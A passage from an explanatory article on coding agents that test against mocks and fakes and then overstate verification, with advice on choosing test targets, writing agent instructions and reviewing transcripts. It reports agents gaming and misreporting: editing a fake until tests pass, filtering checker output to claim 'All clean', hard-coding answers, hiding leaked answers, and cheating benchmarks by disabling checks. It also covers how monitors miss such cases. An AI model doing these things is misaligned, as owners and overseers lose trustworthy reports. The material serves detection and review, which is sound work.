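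These percentages are not rates for ordinary work, because Anthropic chose transcripts that were likely to tempt a model into a dishonest summary. That makes the test harder than usual, but it is easier in other ways. The transcripts are shorter than those with similar failures in real use, and the model only has to describe finished work. More importantly, the failures were visible in the transcripts, whereas all 24 tests had passed when the shop's agent wrote its report. That agent would have had to recognise the limitation of its tests for itself. A model could therefore get a perfect score on Anthropic's test without ever mentioning that it had used a mock.

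Another of Anthropic's tests is closer in this respect, because the model has to volunteer how it got a good result. The researchers set problems that Claude could solve with the company's internal data, arranged for the answers to leak while it worked, and checked whether its final message mentioned the leak. Only Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 mentioned it without being asked. Even when the instructions asked the model to report leaks, Mythos 5 failed to do so in about a quarter of the runs where it had seen one.

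In this test, the models admitted seeing the leak in the vast majority of cases when the researchers asked a direct follow-up question. But when the instructions described using leaked data as "cheating", all the models became less likely to mention it in their final explanation. If a developer condemns mocks in the same terms, agents might report them less often without using them any less.

Disclosure can also be technically complete and still mislead. In one test, a script for analysing users' ages treated missing ages as zero, which pulled the average down. Opus 4.8 corrected the error and told the user. Mythos 5 mentioned the zeros but called them a "convention" and kept them. An agent could similarly describe a fake payment provider as "the test environment", and a user who didn't know about the fake would probably think this meant the provider's own test service.

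Agents' reports seem to be getting more honest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says that this next version of the model is less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints, invent inputs or "falsely claim to have completed tasks". Under pressure, however, it is less honest and more often follows instructions to say something it knows is false if the harm seems small. All of these results come from one company's tests of its own models. Such tests can reveal problems, as they did here, but they are weak evidence of how other companies' agents behave.

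### An experiment that would measure the behaviour

None of this work measures how often an agent relies on a stand-in without saying so when it could have used the real system. An experiment could measure this by controlling how easy the real system is to reach.

The researchers would prepare a set of programming tasks like the shop's refund problem. In each one, the code would depend on another component, with an integration fault between the two. They would then assign runs of the same agent at random to three conditions:

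- **Easy.** The real component is running, the agent has a working key, and the project's instructions explain how to call it. It replies within a second.
- **Slow.** Everything is the same, but each reply takes ten minutes.
- **Impossible.** The network blocks the component, and the agent has no key.

The task, testing instructions and overall time limit would be the same throughout. For a payment provider, the "real component" would have to be a private installation of its actual software, so that no money moves and the researchers can reset it after each run.

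The main measurement would be whether the finished code had exchanged the relevant messages with the real component before the agent wrote its report. The component's own log can show this, so there is no need to rely on the agent's account. An agent that used a fake for quick tests and then tried the real component would not count as relying on a stand-in. People who didn't know which condition the agent was in would read each final report and judge whether a user could tell what the checks had run on. A hidden test of the finished code would show how much the choice between a stand-in and the real component mattered.

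The number of runs depends on the difference that the researchers want to detect. Let *p₁* and *p₂* be the shares of runs that rely on a stand-in in two conditions. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, each condition needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Telling 10% from 20% would take 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 200 runs per condition. Telling 10% from 15% would take nearly 700, and telling 10% from 40% would take about 30.

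The formula assumes independent runs, but repeated runs of one task are correlated, since an agent that fakes the provider once will probably do it again. With 20 runs on each of ten tasks, even a weak correlation of 0.1 between runs of the same task would nearly triple the number of runs needed. Writing 200 different tasks and running each one once in every condition would be better.

Disclosure is harder to measure in the easy condition, where it matters most. If 20% of 200 runs relied on a stand-in, the researchers would have only 40 reports to judge. If half of those mentioned the stand-in, the true disclosure rate could be from about 35% to 65%. The impossible condition would produce many more reports to judge, but admitting to a stand-in may be easier for an agent that had no alternative.

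The pattern of results would help to separate the possible reasons for using stand-ins, especially with a few additional conditions:

| Result | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| Agents rely on stand-ins only when the real component is impossible to reach | Lack of access |
| Reliance rises sharply when the component is slow | Cost and time |
| Reliance in the easy condition falls when the project's existing tests use real components | Imitation |
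| Reliance in the easy condition falls when the request itself repeats how to reach the component | Overlooked instructions |
| Reliance in the easy condition is higher after reinforcement learning than before it | Reward for passing tests |

Only a model's developer could test the last of these, because the test requires versions of the model from different stages of training. Giving the same tasks to human programmers would show whether agents differ from people in this respect.

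Even in a carefully designed experiment, an agent that suspects it is being tested might take more care than usual. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 is somewhat more likely than many recent Claude models to consider that it may be in a test. The researchers could reduce this risk by using real projects and ordinary requests. They could also compare the results with a sample of everyday sessions, like Anthropic's 886, and record for each claim of verification whether the real system was available and whether the agent had used it.

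## Choosing what the agent should check against

Before the session begins, a developer can decide what the agent will test against, instead of leaving the agent to choose. The developer starts with the claim that the test has to support.

### From a claim to its boundaries

"The double refunds are fixed" is too vague to test. A better version is "When a refund takes too long, the service finds out what happened to the first request before it sends another." This gives the agent an event to trigger and a result to look for. Huo and colleagues point out that the result may lie outside the program's own output, in files, database entries or calls to outside services.

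The next step is to list the boundaries that the claim crosses, which are the places where the service's code meets something it doesn't control. At each one, the developer asks whether the claim could turn out false if the other side behaved differently. If it could, the test needs something faithful there. If not, a crude stand-in will do. For the refund claim, the list might look like this:

| Boundary | What the claim depends on | What to test against |
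|---|---|---|
| Payment provider | How it reports a slow refund, and how soon a lookup finds one | The provider's test service |
| Access key | Permission to look up refunds | The service's own key, for one lookup |
| Refund database | Half-finished refunds surviving a restart | The same database software, in a staging copy |
| Clock | Nothing beyond the time it gives | A stub |
| E-mail service | Nothing | A stub |

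### Five things to test against

From most to least faithful, the options are usually the deployed system with a test account, a staging copy, recorded traffic, a fake maintained by the component's owner, and a mock written by the agent.

A test on the deployed system uses the real code, settings, permissions and network. The shop's owner could buy something with their own card and refund it, losing only any fees. But the owner can't make a bank respond slowly, so the refund would probably go through normally and wouldn't show what happens when a request times out.

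A staging copy gives the tester more control than the deployed system, at the expense of some fidelity. An agent can fill it with half-finished refunds, restart it and reset it afterwards. The provider's test service is also a staging copy, although the provider runs it. Staging copies drift from the deployed system unless someone keeps their versions and settings up to date, and they usually have less traffic and tidier data.

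Recorded traffic contains what the real component sent. The shop has already paid double refunds, so its logs may include the provider's "pending" responses. Reading one would have corrected the agent's assumption without any test requests. But a recording can't show how the component would respond to a new request, and it goes out of date. It may also contain customers' names and payment details, which somebody has to remove.

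A fake maintained by the component's owner can handle new requests and remember earlier ones. The owner knows how the component behaves and is the first to know when it changes. But the shop can't count on an outside company to supply a fake, and even a good one may simplify the real component's delays and permissions.

The agent can write a mock immediately and make it produce any failure. A mock is sensible for finding slips in the service's own code, but its responses are only as good as the agent's information. The agent should therefore base each response on a recording or a passage in the documentation, and note which. The instructions for Home Assistant, quoted by Hora and Robbes, call for "fixtures with realistic JSON data", meaning saved responses in the real service's format. That is better than nothing, but a programmer who wrongly believes that the provider raises an exception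 will still consider a mock that raises one realistic.

The order of these options can change with the claim being checked. For the timeout fix, one recorded "pending" response is better evidence than a staging copy that always replies immediately. Developers can also combine the options, using a fake after every edit and the provider's test service before a release.

### When a live test is the wrong choice

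A test on the deployed system can do irreversible damage, and it can also harm people who never agreed to take part. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) describe how the Brazilian bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents. They object to starting with live experiments because these would expose customers to failures that can erode their trust.

Live tests can also be slow. Nubank's simulator produced 100 conversations in under ten minutes on average, so its developers could try 29 combinations of model and settings, more than most companies would try on real customers. These trials used more than 16,000 simulated conversations.

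Letting an agent read real customer records also creates a privacy problem. The agent copies the records into its transcript, and the harness usually sends that text to the company that runs the model. This also happens when the real records are in a staging copy. Invented data avoids the problem but may leave out the unusual cases that cause faults, such as a customer who paid in yen.

An agent may also have more access than anyone intended. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how a misconfigured test setup let Anthropic's models reach real outside systems, and the models treated them as part of the exercise.

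These are good reasons to keep an agent from issuing refunds through the live provider, but they don't rule out all contact with it. Looking up one old refund with the service's own key would show whether the key permits lookups, without moving any money. Because the same key can create refunds, a person or a fixed script should do the lookup, not an agent that chooses its own commands.

### A contract test for refunds

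If the agent uses a fake for most of its tests, somebody has to find out whether the fake behaves like the provider. A contract test does this by running the same cases on both. At the shop, it would work as follows:

1. The developer lists the exchanges that the service relies on. The provider's documentation is a good place to start, because a list of possible statuses would include "pending" and so suggest a case for it.
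2. The developer or the agent writes a test for each case. The test takes the provider as an input, so the same code can call either the fake or the provider's test service.
3. The tests run on both, and the developer looks for differences.

The results might be:

| Case | Agent's fake | Provider's test service |
|---|---|---|
| Refund £20 of a £20 payment | "refunded" | "refunded" |
| Refund more than the customer paid | Refused | Refused |
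| Refund when the bank is slow | Exception | "pending" |
| Look up a refund immediately | Found | Not found for several seconds |

The third case would have exposed the agent's mistake. If the agent wrote the test, the test would expect an exception, so it would pass on the fake and fail on the provider's test service. The developer would then change the expected answer to "pending", and the test would fail on the fake until somebody corrected the fake. A test of the service itself with the corrected fake would then show a second refund request after a "pending" response, a fault that customers would otherwise have found.

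To test the third case, the developer needs a way to make the bank respond slowly. Some payment providers publish special card numbers that trigger particular results in their test services. If this provider doesn't, the developer can look for a recorded example of a slow response. If there is no recording either, there is no real behaviour to compare the fake with, and its behaviour on timeouts should be reported as a guess.

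Contract tests cover only the cases somebody thought to include, and the provider's test service may differ from its live one. For example, the table has no case for a missing permission, because a test key may allow more than the live key does.

The tests on the fake take seconds and can run after every change. The tests on the provider's service can run once a day, before each release, and whenever the shop upgrades the provider's client library. If they run every *d* days and the provider changes something they cover, at a random time, the fake will be out of date for *d*/2 days on average, and *d* days at most, before a test shows it. The average is half a day with daily tests and three and a half days with weekly ones.

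A test on the real side can fail because the provider's test service is down, even if the provider hasn't changed anything, so these tests should alert somebody without blocking unrelated work. Suppose the provider has renamed "refunded" to "completed". The live service may already be repeating refunds, so the urgent step is to make it accept both words. The developer then updates the contract test and the fake, and reruns the service's own tests with the new fake.

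An agent can do most of this work, but asking it to "make the contract tests pass" is dangerous because it could do so by changing the expected word in the contract test and the fake, without changing the service.

### Replacing as little as possible

What a stand-in replaces matters as much as how good the stand-in is. The shop's agent replaced the provider's client library along with the provider, so its tests could never show that the library resends requests automatically. The agent could have kept the library and changed only the address and key to send requests to the provider's test service. If the provider had no test service, the agent could have written a small server to answer the library's requests. The server's answers might still have been wrong, but the tests would have run the real library.

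*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger system, in which an agent decides which chemical samples a laboratory should measure next. The agent sends its requests to an instrument that separates a mixture and identifies the molecules in it. One setting replaces the instrument with a simulator and changes nothing else, so the agent still registers samples, saves plans and writes measurements in the laboratory's real records.

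The simulated instrument also follows the real one's rules for access. Only one session can control it at a time, and its queue can fill up. A tester can deliberately fill the queue or have another session take control, whereas on the real instrument both depend on what other people are doing.

Every test against the real record store adds entries to it, so Liu and colleagues put these entries in a throwaway project. Their second mode replaces the store with an in-memory version and uses a controlled clock. This makes runs repeatable, but it can't expose a fault in the real database or in the connection to it.

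The simulator can return files from real measurements. Liu and colleagues had already measured all 28 samples, so they could run 23 simulated campaigns with different limits on the number of measurements. The agent found the best sample whenever the limit was eight or more. These runs are useful evidence about how the agent chooses samples, although they cover only one set. They are weaker evidence about how it handles failed measurements, because the simulator has one file for each sample and returns the same data when the agent measures that sample again. On the real instrument, a second attempt might succeed where the first failed.

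The work on the real instrument also exposed a weakness in the approval process. About 20 minutes after approving a limit of 20 measurements, the researcher raised it to 30 so that every sample could be measured. The interface had no way to change an approved plan, so the new limit went into the records without passing through the approval step. A simulator of the instrument wouldn't have revealed this, because the problem arose from a person changing their mind.

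Nubank's simulator, Snowglobe, replaces a different part of the system. A language model plays the customer and makes up the answers when the customer-service agent uses a tool, such as one that orders a new card. Tools that only read information, such as a search of help pages, may remain real. Alcobaça and colleagues write that testing the tools themselves "is not an aim here" and acknowledge that delays, stored data and the tools' effects on other systems remain untested.

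That is a reasonable place for the stand-in if the claim is that the agent understands customers and doesn't pass them to human staff unnecessarily. The simulator even caught some failed tool calls and a model server that lacked the software to read tool calls. It couldn't show that a customer who asks for a new card will receive one. A similar simulator at the shop could test whether a chatbot asks for the order number, but it couldn't detect double refunds.

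Nubank also compared the simulator's results with real ones for four versions of an agent that customers had used. The simulator correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the middle two. Simulated customers used a median of 111 words per conversation, compared with 19 for real ones. Four versions are too few to show how reliable the ranking is, so Nubank uses the simulator to choose candidates and then tries them on some of its customers. In one trial, the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for human help was 4.9 percentage points higher than with the previous agent.

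### Checking a replica against the original

Sometimes the agent has to build a large replica, and contract tests for every part of it would take too long. *WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful model for this. It describes a system that rebuilds real websites so that other agents can practise on the copies instead of the originals.

One agent, the builder, explores the original site and records its pages, images and behaviour, including what the page looked like before and after each action. The builder then writes a working copy and tests it. The system freezes the copy, and a second agent, the verifier, operates it in a separate session and compares the results with the evidence from the original. The verifier can't edit the code, so it can't repair the copy it is judging.

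If the recordings show how the original site behaves and the copy behaves differently, the builder receives the details and repairs the copy. If the recordings don't settle the question, the system collects more evidence from the original site. In both cases, the system then freezes the new version and checks it again.

Xie and colleagues examined 229 pairs of builder and verifier reports. The builder's own tests had passed in 219 of them, yet the verifier found differences from the original in 39 pairs, spread over 22 sites. In one case, the builder's check of the site's images and other files had passed, but the verifier found broken files and images that still came from outside the copy. These figures don't measure how much a verifier helps in general, because the two reports were strictly matched to the same version of the copy in only one of the 39 pairs, and there was no comparison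 group without a verifier.

The study also shows why a replica needs tests of the behaviour that matters. On five sites, WebAnything's copies looked more like the originals than copies that people had helped to make (average pixel similarity of 0.92 versus 0.81). But they passed only 19 of 30 tests of how the sites worked, while the other copies passed 23. A replica also goes out of date like any other stand-in, and Xie and colleagues have not yet tested how well their system keeps up with changes to the original site.

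The shop could use the same method for its fake provider. A second agent would receive the finished fake, the provider's documentation and any recordings, but no permission to edit. For each response in the fake, it would look for evidence that the real provider responds that way. It would find none for the exception on a timeout, so the next step would be to get an example from the logs or the test service.

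Anthropic also recommends a separate verifier. Its *Give Claude a feedback loop* explains that a new session can judge the code without the assumptions that produced it. The new session still needs evidence from the deployed system, or it may make the same guess. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code, *Best practices*, warns that a reviewer told to look for gaps will usually report some, even in sound work. Asking for evidence with each finding makes the false ones easier to dismiss.

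### Instructions for the agent

The developer's choice has no effect unless the agent knows about it. Many projects keep standing instructions in a file that the agent reads at the start of each session. For the refund service, they might read:

> Before you finish a change to refunds, run `make refund-check`, which uses the payment provider's test service and includes a refund that the bank is slow to process. The test key is in `.env.test`. You may use the fake provider in `tests/fakes` for quick tests while you work. Never use the live key or contact any outside system that this file doesn't name. If you can't reach the test service, try once more. If that fails, report the check as "not run" and include the error message. Don't substitute a fake. In your final message, list every check with its command, its result and what it ran against (live system, test service, recording, fake or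 mock). Use "verified" only for behaviour you checked on the live system or the test service.

With these instructions, the agent might report on the refund fix, "24 tests passed against the fake provider. I could not run the refund check because the test service rejected the key." This is less pleasant to read than "fixed and verified", but the owner can tell from it what to do next.

A harsh rule might discourage disclosure, as the word "cheating" did in Anthropic's tests, so the wording permits the fake and doesn't treat it as misconduct.

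Some developers prefer to ban stand-ins completely. *KISS Sorcar* (Sen, 2026) includes the instructions for a coding agent of the same name, which must write only end-to-end tests and use no "mocks, patches, fakes, or test doubles". Sen argues that tests full of mocks can pass while the system is broken, and that end-to-end tests make the model think about what the code really depends on. The agent solved 62.2% of the tasks on Terminal Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, compared with 58% for Claude Code. That result reflects the whole agent, so it doesn't show whether the ban helped. A ban would prevent the shop from testing rare failures that the provider's test service can't produce.

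Evidence on whether agents obey such files is mixed. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared 6,541 commits by agents with instruction files from 268 projects. The agents followed the instructions more often than not, but with a sharp split: they followed some consistently and others essentially never. Some of this split may come from a lack of data, because about a quarter of the instructions applied to only one commit and could only have a success rate of 0% or 100%.

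The study also provides little evidence about instructions to run something, because a commit seldom shows whether the agent ran it. Of 767 clear instructions about building and running software, the researchers' classifier marked only 189 as checkable from the files. An instruction to use the provider's test service is similarly hard to check, which is one reason to ask for a label on every result.

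Better evidence supports naming the exact tool or command. Voria and colleagues cite an experiment by Gloaguen and others in which agents used tools far more often when the instruction file named them. Files written by developers also slightly increased the share of tasks agents solved, but instruction files in general raised costs by about 20%.

Anthropic advises giving the agent a check it can run, and asking for the command and its output instead of a statement that the work succeeded. It also suggests ending the specification for a large feature with an end-to-end test. Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* recommends that developers write down the checks they keep making by hand so the agent can make them too. If the shop's owner always looks at the provider's website after a refund to see how many payments went out, that step belongs in the instructions.

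Anthropic describes rule files as advisory and warns that an agent may ignore rules in a long one. For checks that must happen every time, Claude Code has *hooks*, scripts that run automatically at set points in a session. One kind runs when the agent tries to finish and keeps it working until the script passes. The shop could use this kind to run the refund check on the provider's test service, whatever the agent chose to test. Claude Code lets the agent finish anyway after eight blocked attempts in a row, so the script should also save its result where the owner will see it.

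## Reading the agent's record to see what was tested

Clear instructions make an agent's report more useful, but someone still has to check whether the agent followed them. After the session, a reviewer usually has the final report, the code changes and the transcript.

This check is worth making routine. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* examined 435 reports from real sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. That figure covers every kind of mistaken claim, including wrong counts, so the share that involved stand-ins is unknown. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported, 56 treated a real edit or a limited check as proof of something broader, as in the plugin test with a mock client.

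### Tracing a claim to the code that ran

The reviewer works backwards from the report:

1. List the claims that will decide whether to accept, merge or deploy the work.
2. For each claim, find the command that supports it and read the full output.
3. Find what that command executed.
4. Find who wrote each thing it executed, and when.
5. Rewrite the claim so that it covers only what ran.

A command supports an agent's claim of verification only if it ran after the last change to the code. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) therefore counts a "verified=true" mark as unsupported if no relevant check followed the final change, even if the code later proves correct. It found unsupported marks in 22 of 510 runs of one version of a system and 32 of 510 runs of another. These counts are rough because an AI assistant did the review and could see the overall results.

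A command's full output matters because agents often filter it. In one session from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, an agent ran a code checker and kept only the lines containing the word "Checked". The one remaining line showed that the checker had processed 236 files, and the agent reported "All clean". A later run found a formatting error. Reviewers should also compare the numbers an agent reports with those in its record. In *AgentSWE*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two tasks had scored zero in every round, although its own record showed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them.

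The reviewer finds out what a test executed by opening the test file and following its imports and settings. An import's name can be misleading because Python may load a file from the project folder instead of an installed library with the same name. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) studied agents in projects where such a file contained a hidden payload. The payload ran in 62 trials, but only 13 of the final reports mentioned the security problem. One agent claimed that the file had never run, although an audit confirmed 19 executions.

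At the shop, a local file called `payclient.py` could replace the provider's client library without the word "mock" appearing anywhere. Running `python -c "import payclient; print(payclient.__file__)"` in the folder and environment the tests used shows which file Python loads.

To check a claim about a running service, the reviewer also needs to know which version was running. In another session from the study of unfaithful reports, an agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but its output showed an older version, and the new one had not started.

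The project's version history shows who added a file and when, and the transcript shows which files the agent wrote during the session. The transcript may be the only record of a scratch file that the agent later deleted.

### Signs of a stand-in

Some lines in a transcript or a code change suggest that a check ran on a stand-in. Each also has an innocent reading:

| Sign | Example | Innocent reading | Question that settles it |
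|---|---|---|---|
| Patched import | `@patch("refunds.service.provider")` | The test is about the service's own logic | Does the claim depend on how the provider behaves? |
| In-memory database | `sqlite3.connect(":memory:")` | The query works the same way in the real database | Does the claim depend on a restart, simultaneous users or a rule in the real database? |
| Local address | `PROVIDER_HOST=127.0.0.1` | A program at that address forwards requests to the provider's test service | Which program was listening there? |
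| Test data written in the session | `WRITE tests/data/slow_refund.json` | The agent copied a real response from the shop's logs | Where in the transcript did the agent read the original? |
| Function copied into the test file | `def request_refund(...)` in `test_refunds.py` | A helper happens to have the same name | Does the test call the service's version? |
| Simulation mode | `SIMULATE=1 make refund-check` | The project's instructions require it for routine tests | Which components does the setting replace? |
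| No trace of the real service | `24 passed in 0.31s` | The client library prints nothing when a request succeeds | Does the provider's own log show a request at that time? |

Good test suites also contain several of these signs, so finding one is only a reason to check what was tested. The running time is often the quickest clue, because a test that really waits ten seconds for a slow bank to respond cannot finish in 0.31 seconds.

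Some stand-ins show none of these signs. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes a session in which the model edited a research draft to claim that it had computed and verified an equation. The script had assigned the known answer instead of computing it from the integral. A reviewer can catch this by finding where a reported value first enters the program and checking that it comes from a calculation or a measurement, not from a line such as `result = 0.6931`.

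### The refund session in ten lines

Suppose the transcript of the refund session, shortened to ten lines, looks like this:

```
01 14:02 READ   refunds/service.py
02 14:03 RUN    python -m refunds.ping        -> provider unreachable
03 14:04 EDIT   refunds/service.py            on ProviderTimeout, look up first request
04 14:05 WRITE  tests/fakes/provider.py       new file
05 14:06 WRITE  tests/test_refund_timeout.py  new file
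06 14:07 RUN    pytest tests/test_refund_timeout.py  -> 22 passed, 2 failed
07 14:07 EDIT   tests/fakes/provider.py       raise ProviderTimeout if slow=True
08 14:08 RUN    pytest tests/test_refund_timeout.py  -> 24 passed in 0.31s
09 14:08 RUN    git add -A; git commit -m "Fix double refunds"
10 14:09 REPORT "Double refunds fixed and verified. All 24 tests pass."
```

The claim that all 24 tests pass is true. Line 8 shows the passes, and the agent edited nothing afterwards.

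The claim that the double refunds are fixed and verified rests on the same command. To see what it executed, the reviewer opens the new test file, which begins:

```
from refunds.service import request_refund
from tests.fakes.provider import FakeProvider
```

The tests therefore ran the service's real code with a fake provider. The agent created this fake in line 4, a minute after it wrote the timeout handling in line 3.

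In line 7, the agent responded to two failed tests by editing the fake instead of the service. This may be innocent, since the fake may not have been able to simulate a timeout before. But it matters how the agent knew that the real provider raises an exception. It had read the service's code, but no documentation or recorded response from the provider, and its one attempt to reach the provider had failed. That explains why the agent used a fake, but not why the report left out the failed attempt.

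The agent should have written, "All 24 tests pass against a fake provider that I wrote. I could not reach the real one and guessed that it raises an exception on a timeout, so I have not verified that the double refunds are fixed."

### Grading the evidence

A reviewer with a dozen claims to check needs a short way to record such findings. One option is to grade the evidence for each claim by what ran:

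| Grade | What ran | Example for the refund claim |
|---|---|---|
| A | The final code with the deployed system or a staging copy, in the situation that the claim describes | The service handles a slow refund on the provider's test service |
| B | The final code with a stand-in that somebody has compared with the real component for this behaviour | The fake returns "pending", as a recorded response does |
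| C | The final code with a stand-in that nobody has compared | The 24 tests in the log |
| D | A copy or an earlier version of the code, or only a build | The agent tests a pasted function in a scratch file |
| E | Nothing | The agent reads the code and concludes that it works |

The grade applies to a claim, not to a test suite. A C may be good enough for a claim that doesn't depend on the provider, such as how the service rounds an amount.

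Liu (2026), in *Beyond Object Validation*, published a four-level scheme in July 2026 that sorts evidence differently. Liu used it to examine failures in three systems from one research programme:

- **E1:** a fresh run, or a current file that the reviewer can inspect directly.
- **E2:** a development log that shows a failure and its repair.
- **E3:** current code or a specification that supports a claim about how something works.
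- **E4:** stated intent, or a historical account that nobody has reproduced.

Liu's levels describe how directly a reviewer can check the evidence, so they can differ from grades based on what ran. If the reviewer reruns the 24 tests on the fake, the result is E1 evidence but still a C. A saved log of the fix working on the provider's test service would be an A, but at best E2. Both the level and the grade are worth recording.

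Liu has a separate rule for stand-ins, which forbids relabelling evidence from prepared test data as live. One of the three systems had no labels to distinguish prepared, cached and live evidence. It also produced a release that passed every automated check. The report gave 100 points, but the underlying records supported 60 points and a failed certificate. Liu has not yet compared the full set of proposed rules with existing checks.

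*FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, labels the strongest check an agent ran as relevant tests, unrelated tests, a manual check of behaviour, only a build, or no check. It also records whether the checks exercised all the acceptance criteria. This would help a reviewer notice tests unrelated to a claim, but relevant tests receive the same label whether they use a fake or the real component.

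### CAISI's search for cheating

Nobody can read hundreds of sessions a week this closely. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, faced this problem when it searched its stored transcripts for agents that had cheated in evaluations. Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how evaluators built it. Cheating is a broader problem than undisclosed stand-ins, but both can produce a recorded success that people can understand only by reading the transcript.

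CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a method in which three AI models review each transcript. Each model receives a list of known ways to cheat on the benchmark, examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating, the task's original score and its intended solution. It returns a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI reported detections with an average confidence of at least 5.

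People then validated every case in which cheating had apparently led to success. The rates were:

| Benchmark | What the agents did | Share of transcripts, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | Looked up a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | Disabled checks or wrote code just for the tests | 0.2% |
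| CVE-Bench, internal version (attacks on servers) | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the specified weakness | 4.8% |

These rates are lower bounds because, as CAISI warns, its tool may have missed cases. Human validation removes false alarms but doesn't catch cheating in transcripts the tool didn't flag. CAISI also collected the transcripts for other purposes, with different models and numbers of attempts on each benchmark, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how often current agents cheat.

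In CVE-Bench, the agent attacks a program on a remote server and may study a local copy of its source code. At least seven models edited the local copy to make it easier to attack, presumably trying to change the program on the server, but the server was unaffected. This closely resembles testing on a stand-in, and a reviewer who saw an attack succeed on the edited copy could easily mistake it for success on the real target.

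CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that reviewing models were more reliable when they had more context. The models struggled to infer whether an agent had succeeded, and they flagged fewer legitimate solutions once they were given the intended one. CAISI started with oversensitive reviewers because people could discard false alarms later. The shop could look for stand-ins the same way by giving the reviewing models the table of signs, the list of boundaries that each claim crosses, and the addresses of the real services.

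### Monitors with measured error rates

CAISI gives no estimate of how many cases its tool missed. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, measured this for four similar tools, called scanners, by comparing their results with human grades. With GPT-5.4 as the reviewing model, the results were:

| What the scanner looked for | Problems it found | Flags that were correct |
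|---|---|---|
| Answers that the agent could see | 70% | 39% |
| Unclear requirements for the answer | 25% | 37% |
| Tasks that the agent could pass by guessing | 93% | 62% |
| Failed tools or connections | 74% | 16% |

The last scanner is the most relevant to stand-ins, because an agent often writes one after failing to reach a real service. The scanner raised many false alarms, perhaps because commands often fail for ordinary reasons and it had no information about which failures the benchmark intended. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewing model, it found only 17% of the problems. Both results are uncertain because the human-graded sample contained only ten such problems.

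Even a run of clean transcripts may prove little. Suppose a share *v* of sessions contains a problem and a scanner finds a share *s* of them. The chance that it flags none of the affected sessions among *n* transcripts is:

P(no problem found) = (1 − vs)ⁿ

If 5% of sessions have the problem and the scanner detects half of those, it needs to scan about 120 transcripts to bring the chance of finding none down to 5%. A person who detects 80% of the affected sessions would need to read about 75. Mohl and colleagues recommend the same numbers as minimums.

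FaithDetector, from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, is closer to the procedure for a human reviewer because it compares each claim in a report with the transcript. It uses GPT-6 Astra to look for the kinds of mistake that the researchers had found in earlier sessions. In a test on 2,356 human-labelled claims, 91% of those it flagged were unfaithful, and it found 87% of all the unfaithful claims.

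Those percentages imply that about 480 of the claims were unfaithful, and that FaithDetector missed about 60 of them and raised about 40 false alarms. The same model missed about 195 when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. In one false alarm, the agent had reported that installing some packages created a file. Installation normally does this, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards.

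FaithDetector's true error rates may be higher than reported because, as the researchers acknowledge, it and the human labels could share mistakes. They also give no separate rates for claims that rest on mocks, and OpenAI gives none for the monitor that caught the assigned answer to the equation. Before relying on a monitor to find undisclosed stand-ins, a developer should try it on sessions where they already know what the tests ran on.

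Simple programs can help too. The comparison in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* needed only counts and fixed word lists, so it takes little compute and is repeatable, but it can find only patterns that somebody thought to list.

### Limits of the record

Even a perfect reading of the refund transcript wouldn't reveal that the provider returns "pending", because the provider's real behaviour appears nowhere in it.

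*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes agents whose engineering programs passed the agents' own checks but failed an independent evaluation. The researchers analysed the transcripts of all 249 failed attempts to see what had gone wrong with the agents' checks. Without the independent evaluation, they would not have known which attempts had failed.

The record can also be incomplete or misread. In the study of module shadowing, some agents deleted or overwrote the file that would have shown the payload had run, and the researchers needed a separate history of the file system to find out what had happened. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents with a rules file and found a fault in the software that reads transcripts. The software marked the rules file as read in every Codex CLI step, including 36 steps in which the file did not exist. The author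 also flagged 15 reports for claiming too much, then withdrew two of the flags after rereading.

Transcripts are also hard to review because they are long. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 transcripts, many of them equivalent to dozens of pages. Mohl and colleagues cite evaluations that use between 100 million and a billion tokens per task. A reviewer can make the reading manageable by working backwards from a few important claims, but may miss a harmful command that no claim mentions.

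Finally, the agent's own account can mislead the reviewer. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) asked five AI models to distinguish real successes from false ones in customer-service sessions. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a real one, so guessing would score 0.5. No model scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. Three of the models that Advani examined more closely tended to accept confident closing messages as evidence that the agent had finished the task.

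Hiding the final message slightly improved the scores of four of the five models, with the best score rising from 0.58 to 0.64. All five are older models, and FaithDetector's results suggest that newer ones can do better when they check one claim at a time. A reviewer still needs the final message because it contains the claims to check. OpenAI found that a monitor that read only GPT-5.6's reasoning missed some cases in which the model presented unverified work as complete only in its final message. It is safer to copy the claims from the report first, then work out what ran from the commands and their outputs, and read the agent's explanation last.

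## Confirming the result on the deployed system

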